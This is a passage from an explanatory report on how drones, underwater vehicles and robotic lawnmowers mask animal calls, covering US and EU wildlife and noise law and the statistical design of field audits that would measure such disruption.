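If no hour or height suits every species, compare what each would lose. A frog that breeds on only ten nights a year loses 10% of its season if a machine disrupts one night, while a bird that sings on 60 mornings loses less than 2% if the machine disrupts one morning. On that measure, the machine should disturb the bird. The answer could change if the bird were endangered and the frog common, and no formula can settle how much rarity should count. A person should make that choice and write the reason in the specification, so that others can challenge it.

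## Legal duties and how an audit could test for disruption

The main US and EU rules on wildlife disturbance and machine noise don't explicitly protect animal communication, so a machine can comply with all of them and still mask animal calls. The rules also differ in what someone has to prove and in whether they measure noise based on animal or human hearing.

| Rule | Who has to show what | Whose hearing sets the measure |
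|---|---|---|
| US Marine Mammal Protection Act | The government, that an act could disturb an animal | The Act sets no noise level |
| EU Habitats and Birds Directives | Usually national authorities, that disturbance was deliberate and, for birds, significant for the population | The directives set no noise level |
| EU drone noise limits | The manufacturer, that the drone is quiet enough | People's |
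| EU underwater noise thresholds | National governments, that enough of the sea is quiet enough | Animals' |
| US environmental review of drone delivery | The aviation agency, that it has considered the likely effects | People's |

### Harassment of marine mammals

US law forbids anyone to harass a marine mammal without permission. The U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* defines harassment as pursuit, torment or annoyance that has the potential to injure a marine mammal, or to disturb one by disrupting its behaviour. NOAA Fisheries' *What does harassment mean under the Marine Mammal Protection Act?* calls the first kind Level A harassment and the second Level B.

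The definition gives migration, breathing, nursing, breeding, feeding and sheltering as examples of behaviour. Communication is not listed, but the words "including, but not limited to" allow for it. NOAA Fisheries' *Ocean Noise* lists disrupted communication among the effects of noise. An AUV that masked whales' courtship calls might also count as disrupting breeding.

The definition requires only the "potential" to disturb, so the government doesn't have to show that any whale missed a call. The test is stricter for military readiness activities and some federal research, where the act must disturb animals, or be likely to, so much that they abandon or significantly alter their natural behaviour. A whale that keeps singing to females that can't hear it hasn't abandoned or significantly altered its behaviour, so masking could fall outside the stricter test.

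The Wildlife Society's *Conservation, controversy and proposed changes to the MMPA* describes a draft bill that would remove the word "potential" for everyone. The government would then need evidence of actual disturbance, which is hard to get when the harm is that an animal's call went unanswered. The U.S. Code still had the existing wording in August 2026.

### Deliberate disturbance in the EU

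The EU has two main laws on disturbing wild animals. The Habitats Directive protects certain species, including all bats, whales and dolphins. Sobotta's *Recent EU case law concerning the Habitats directive* lists disturbance among the deliberate acts that countries must prohibit for these species. The Birds Directive covers every wild bird species native to the EU, but prohibits deliberate disturbance only if the effect is significant for the directive's aims.

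"Deliberate" has a broad meaning in both laws. The European Commission's *Draft Commission Notice on the Guidance document* (2026) explains that a person acts deliberately if they know that birds are present, know that the activity could cause a prohibited harm, and go ahead anyway. The first condition is met if anyone could reasonably expect birds there, for instance from the type and age of a forest. So a drone company that flies over an old wood in May can't avoid responsibility by not looking for nests.

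For birds, the requirement of a significant effect is much harder to meet. In February 2026, the EU's highest court ruled on a planned 1.69-kilometre road in Austria that would carry about 12,000 vehicles a day near breeding skylarks and woodpeckers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice specifies the conditions that a road project must meet* (2026) reports that disturbance counts only if it significantly affects the species' population, so disturbing individual birds is not enough unless the species is so rare that losing a few would endanger it. A delivery route would therefore almost certainly be legal even if its noise drowned out the songs of a dozen chaffinches.

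The court also ruled that there is no deliberate disturbance if mitigation measures, such as working only in certain months, prevent any significant effect. A court expert can confirm that the measures work on the basis of the best available science, and no one can demand documents showing that the same measures have worked before. This makes sense for new technology, which has no track record, but it also means that a court could accept a quieter rotor or a later flight time before anyone has checked whether the change helps birds hear each other.

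The Commission's guidance, which isn't legally binding, partly closes that gap by calling for monitoring after the measures are in place and changes to them if they fail. It also lists factors that would suit a fleet of machines, including how loud the disturbance is, how long it lasts, how often it occurs, and what other activities add to it.

The law may soon become less strict. The Commission has proposed that disturbance should not count as deliberate if a project has taken proportionate steps to avoid significant harm to the population. On 30 September, the Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on the wider proposal (*Simplification*, 2026). Johansson (2026), in *EU-parlamentet röstade för uppluckring av naturskyddet*, reports that the European Parliament voted on 25 November to loosen the nature laws. The Council and Parliament still have to agree on a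 final text.

### Underwater vehicles without an observer

The UK based its offshore rules on the Habitats Directive. In *Development of Environmental Mitigation Measures for the Sound Sources of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Byford and Rushton describe how their employer, the Ministry of Defence, tries to apply those rules to AUVs. The rules define disturbance as impairing an animal's ability to survive, breed, rear young or migrate, or significantly affecting how many animals live in an area. An operator has a defence if it assessed the risk and took all appropriate precautions.

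In practice, the ministry's assessments use temporary hearing loss as the threshold, because researchers can't agree on what counts as a significant change in behaviour. This is a poor threshold for disrupted communication, because a sound can mask a call without causing hearing loss. An assessment could therefore find no risk even where whales can't hear each other.

The usual precaution is to watch or listen for marine mammals near the sonar and turn it down or off if one appears. Observers can do this from the deck of a crewed ship, but an AUV may be many kilometres from its ship, too far for them to monitor the water around it. Byford and Rushton report that UK conservation bodies had not yet suggested any effective alternative. The Royal Navy's software for assessing sonar risk didn't include the high-frequency sonars that AUVs carry, so the ministry had to commission a separate assessment.

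In 2022, EU member states and experts agreed on noise thresholds for whole sea areas. Continuous noise should not exceed a harmful level in more than 20% of a species' habitat in any month. For impulsive noise, such as pile driving, the maximum is 20% of the habitat on any day and 10% on average over a year. The harmful level depends on which indicator species each country chooses, and a country could base it on masking.

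This is the only measure in the table built around animals' hearing, but it is of little use for checking one robot because a single AUV will hardly change the noise across a fifth of a habitat. Standard monitoring also covers continuous noise only in narrow bands around 63 and 125 hertz, and impulsive noise only up to 10 kilohertz. The A18D's main motor tones and a 38-kilohertz echosounder fall outside those ranges.

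Byford and Rushton cite UK guidance for harbour porpoise reserves, which treats noise as significant if it keeps porpoises out of more than 20% of the relevant area on any day, or more than 10% on average over a season. Both thresholds only measure whether porpoises are kept out of an area, so they don't count a porpoise that stays but can't hear its calf.

### Drone noise as people hear it

The EU limits the noise of two classes of small drone. The current limit is 81 dB for drones under 900 grams and rises with weight to about 93 dB for those of almost 4 kilograms. Both figures are A-weighted, so they follow human hearing. They are also sound power levels, which describe all the sound a machine gives off. If the sound spreads equally in all directions, the level at 1 metre is

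81 − 10 log₁₀ 4π ≈ 70 dB.

This is the same as the manufacturer's rating for the Mavic Pro. In the earlier worked example, that drone, hovering at 48 metres, halved the range of a song in a quiet place. A drone can therefore meet the EU limit and still mask birdsong. Many delivery drones are too heavy for either class and have no such limit.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the environmental effects of a drone delivery service before approving it. The FAA has traditionally treated added noise as significant if it raises the average level by at least 1.5 dB, to 65 dB or more. The average is A-weighted, covers 24 hours, and adds 10 dB to noise between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m.

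A daily average can hide a bad hour. Suppose that 100 drones pass a wood between five and six in the morning, each producing 60 dB for 20 seconds. Even with the night penalty, the daily average is only

60 + 10 + 10 log₁₀(2,000/86,400) ≈ 54 dB.

This is far below 65 dB, but drone noise is present for more than half of the hour when the birds sing most. For wildlife, the FAA's main test has been whether a service would jeopardise a threatened or endangered species, so it does not cover common songbirds. The law behind these reviews also requires the agency to consider harm but not to prevent it. Anyone who objects has to persuade a court that the review was inadequate.

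### Steps of an audit

Since legal compliance says so little about communication, an auditor would need a separate test. It could have six steps:

1. Measure the machine's emissions in the bands that the animals use.
2. Record signals before, during and after visits, at sites with and without the machine.
3. Test whether the recorders still detect calls in the machine's noise.
4. Test whether animals still respond to signals.
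5. Check flight or dive logs against the operating rules.
6. Publish the results, including those that show no effect.

The auditor should first measure a machine that has been in service for a while and is carrying its normal load, because worn propellers and extra weight can make it louder. The measurements should include everything it emits, such as modem pings, lamp light and rangefinder ultrasound. Near bats, the microphones need to cover frequencies up to about 100 kilohertz. The auditor also has to measure the natural background at the site, at the hour when the machine will run.

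### Comparing sites with and without the machine

Birds often sing less as the morning goes on, so a fall in song during a flight doesn't prove that the drone caused it. To account for this, an auditor can use a before-after-control-impact design, which involves recording at an exposed site and a similar control site over the same period, then comparing the changes.

Suppose that songs at the exposed site fall from 40 per ten minutes to 24 when the drone arrives, while those at the control site fall from 36 to 30. The remaining share of song, after allowing for the change at the control site, is

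(24/40) / (30/36) = 0.72.

The drone therefore accounts for a fall of about 28%, not the full 40% measured at the exposed site. This assumes that both sites would have changed in the same proportion without the drone. With only one pair of sites, a passing hawk could produce the same result, so the auditor needs several pairs and should choose at random which site in each pair gets the drone.

The control site has to be out of range of the noise but close enough to have the same weather and season. The auditor should choose sites before looking at that day's activity. If the auditor tests only sites that happen to be busy in the first few minutes, activity will probably fall afterwards even if no machine comes.

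If the recordings contain less song, thermal cameras or observers can show whether the birds left or stayed but sang less. Recording after the machine leaves shows how long the effect lasts, and recording on days when people do the same job allows the machine's effect to be compared with theirs.

### Testing the recorders and the listeners

The bat trials showed that a drone's noise can keep microphones from detecting calls. To measure this effect, an auditor can play recorded calls from loudspeakers at several distances, with the machine running and with it off. If the recorder detects 90% of the calls with the machine off and 60% with it running, the noise will reduce detections by a third even if the animals behave as before.

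The auditor can then correct the field results. If detections fall by half during the visits, the share of calls that remains is 0.5 / (60/90) = 0.75, so the animals are calling about 25% less. The correction will be wrong unless the test calls are as loud as real ones and come from the distances and directions where the animals are.

Counting calls, however accurately, measures only the sender's behaviour. To find out whether receivers are affected, an auditor could play alarm calls to wild birds with and without the machine nearby, much as Zhou and colleagues did with recorded noise. If 90% of birds normally flee, about 20 playbacks in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. For a small audit, this may be more useful for the effort than weeks of recording song. The test requires hiding a loudspeaker near the birds and giving them false alarms, so the auditor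 should use as few playbacks as possible.

### How many minutes of recording are enough

A short test can miss a real effect. Suppose that calls arrive at random at a rate of λ₁ per minute without the machine and λ₂ with it. The number of minutes needed in each condition is approximately

t = 7.85 (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)².

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The formula treats the counts as Poisson, so it assumes each call is independent of the others.

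The Quebec bat trial recorded 1.03 passes per minute without the drone. The middle column below uses that rate:

| Fall in bat passes | Minutes per condition if passes are independent | Minutes per condition with clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 15 | 66 |
| 50% | 46 | 200 |
| 20% | 340 | 1,470 |
| 10% | 1,450 | 6,230 |

An audit can detect an effect as large as the one in Quebec in a quarter of an hour, but it needs nearly six hours in each condition to detect a 20% fall. The time needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the fall.

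Real bat passes aren't independent. One bat circling a pond can produce ten passes in a few minutes, and a warm night with plenty of insects raises every count. Twelve recordings from one night therefore contain less information than 12 from different nights. If the correlation between recordings from the same night is ρ and there are m of them, the auditor needs

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as much recording. With 12 five-minute recordings a night and ρ at 0.3, this is 4.3 times as much, as in the right-hand column. To detect a 20% fall, the auditor would need about 25 nights in each condition instead of six.

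Recording both conditions on the same night recovers some of this loss, because a good night for insects raises both counts. Using a control site roughly doubles the time needed at each site, because the count there also varies by chance. With a pilot study of a few nights, the auditor could estimate ρ for the actual site instead of guessing it.

### Null results and logs

A result of "no significant effect" can mean only that the test was too short. Suppose an auditor records bats for 46 minutes in each condition and counts 47 passes both times. The 95% confidence interval for the change in passes still includes a fall of about a third, even if the passes are independent. A machine should pass only if the interval excludes any fall larger than an agreed limit, so that a company can't pass by recording for less time.

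Auditors should publish null results with these intervals. Regulators will overestimate the risk from a typical machine if journals publish only the trials that found a reaction, and underestimate it if companies release only the trials that found none. Registering each trial before it starts would let others see which trials went unpublished.

A field trial also tests only the flights that the auditor watched. The auditor can check the machine's logs to see whether it follows the same rules the rest of the time. This means comparing the logged times, heights and distances with the specification, and checking whether the machine withdrew when a recorder picked up a rise in alarm calls. If 100 randomly chosen flights include no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%.

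Logs come from the operator, so they need an independent check. Many drones have to broadcast their identity and position, and a receiver on the ground can record these broadcasts. Autonomous underwater vehicles are harder to check because satellite positioning doesn't work underwater and the error in their estimated position grows during a dive. A few fixed hydrophones could at least confirm when a vehicle passed and whether its sonar was on.

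### Hedgehogs and robotic lawnmowers

Tests of robotic lawnmowers are a rare precedent for measuring a consumer robot's effect on wild animals. In a 2021 trial of 18 models on dead hedgehogs, the biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues found that every mower had to touch a hedgehog to detect it. None detected young hedgehogs weighing less than 200 grams. Some models caused severe damage, and others caused little or none.

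In the team's first trial, certain features, such as pivoting blades, seemed to reduce the damage. The team later tested 19 models and used the results to design a standard safety test. In this second trial, none of the technical features it examined made a clear difference. These findings support testing each finished model rather than just approving a list of parts.

The tests on dead hedgehogs leave out almost everything that matters for communication, because a dead animal can't hear a motor, smell a mate or run away. During courtship, the male circles the female, often for a long time, while she huffs at him. A mower that never injured a hedgehog could still interrupt this every night. The team also exposed live hedgehogs to a mower with its blades disabled, which gives some evidence about how they react to danger but not about their signals.

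A standard stand-in for an animal would still work for testing masking. A test laboratory could put a loudspeaker where the caller would be and a microphone where the listener would be, then run the machine past them. This would measure the signal-to-noise ratio for a songbird's alarm, a cod's grunt or any other recorded call. Buyers could compare models, and no animals would be needed. The test couldn't measure fear or distraction, so it would replace only part of the field trial.

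### Who should do the audit

Companies know their machines best and have the logs, but they also have the most to lose from a bad audit result. Most of the reassuring claims about robots in use came from the robots' manufacturers. A government operator can have the same conflict of interest. The Ministry of Defence assesses its own AUVs, and Byford and Rushton note that security may limit which sonar details the assessment can use.

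Even an outside auditor has a reason to underreport problems if the company chooses and pays them, since an auditor who finds too much may not be hired again. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India. They assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than auditors hired by factories in the usual way, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. A regulator could organise wildlife audits of robots in the same way, although few people know both acoustics and animal behaviour well enough to do them.

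Cost limits how often full audits can be run. Twenty-five nights per condition is reasonable for a fleet that will cross the same valley for years, but excessive for a single survey flight. A regulator could require noise measurements for every model, and field trials only where many machines will operate or where the site is especially important for breeding. Operators could reduce costs by sharing recordings from control sites and using recorders that run unattended.

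### When the test itself does harm

A field trial exposes animals to the disturbance it is meant to measure. Flying a drone over a courtship ground on 25 mornings might ruin that season's breeding there. A trial near whales might count as harassment, so the auditor would probably need a permit. Testing outside the breeding season is safer but can't show what happens when the signals matter most.

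The auditor can reduce the harm by testing in stages, starting with calculations and loudspeaker tests. A machine that fails these need not be tested near the animals. Field trials can then start at a distance, at sites where the species is common. The rule for stopping a trial should be agreed in advance and based on signs of harm, such as birds leaving their nests. Stopping as soon as the result becomes statistically significant would produce too many false positives, because each extra check of the data adds another chance of one.

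For machines already in use, a better test is for the operator to cancel trips on randomly chosen days and the auditor to compare those days with the rest. If a delivery robot crosses a wood every morning, cancelling half its trips over 50 days gives 25 mornings with the robot and 25 without, and halves the animals' exposure. The comparison will miss any lasting change, such as birds that left when the service began and don't return for one quiet morning. The company also loses 25 deliveries, but that probably costs less than sending a robot and a field team somewhere new.
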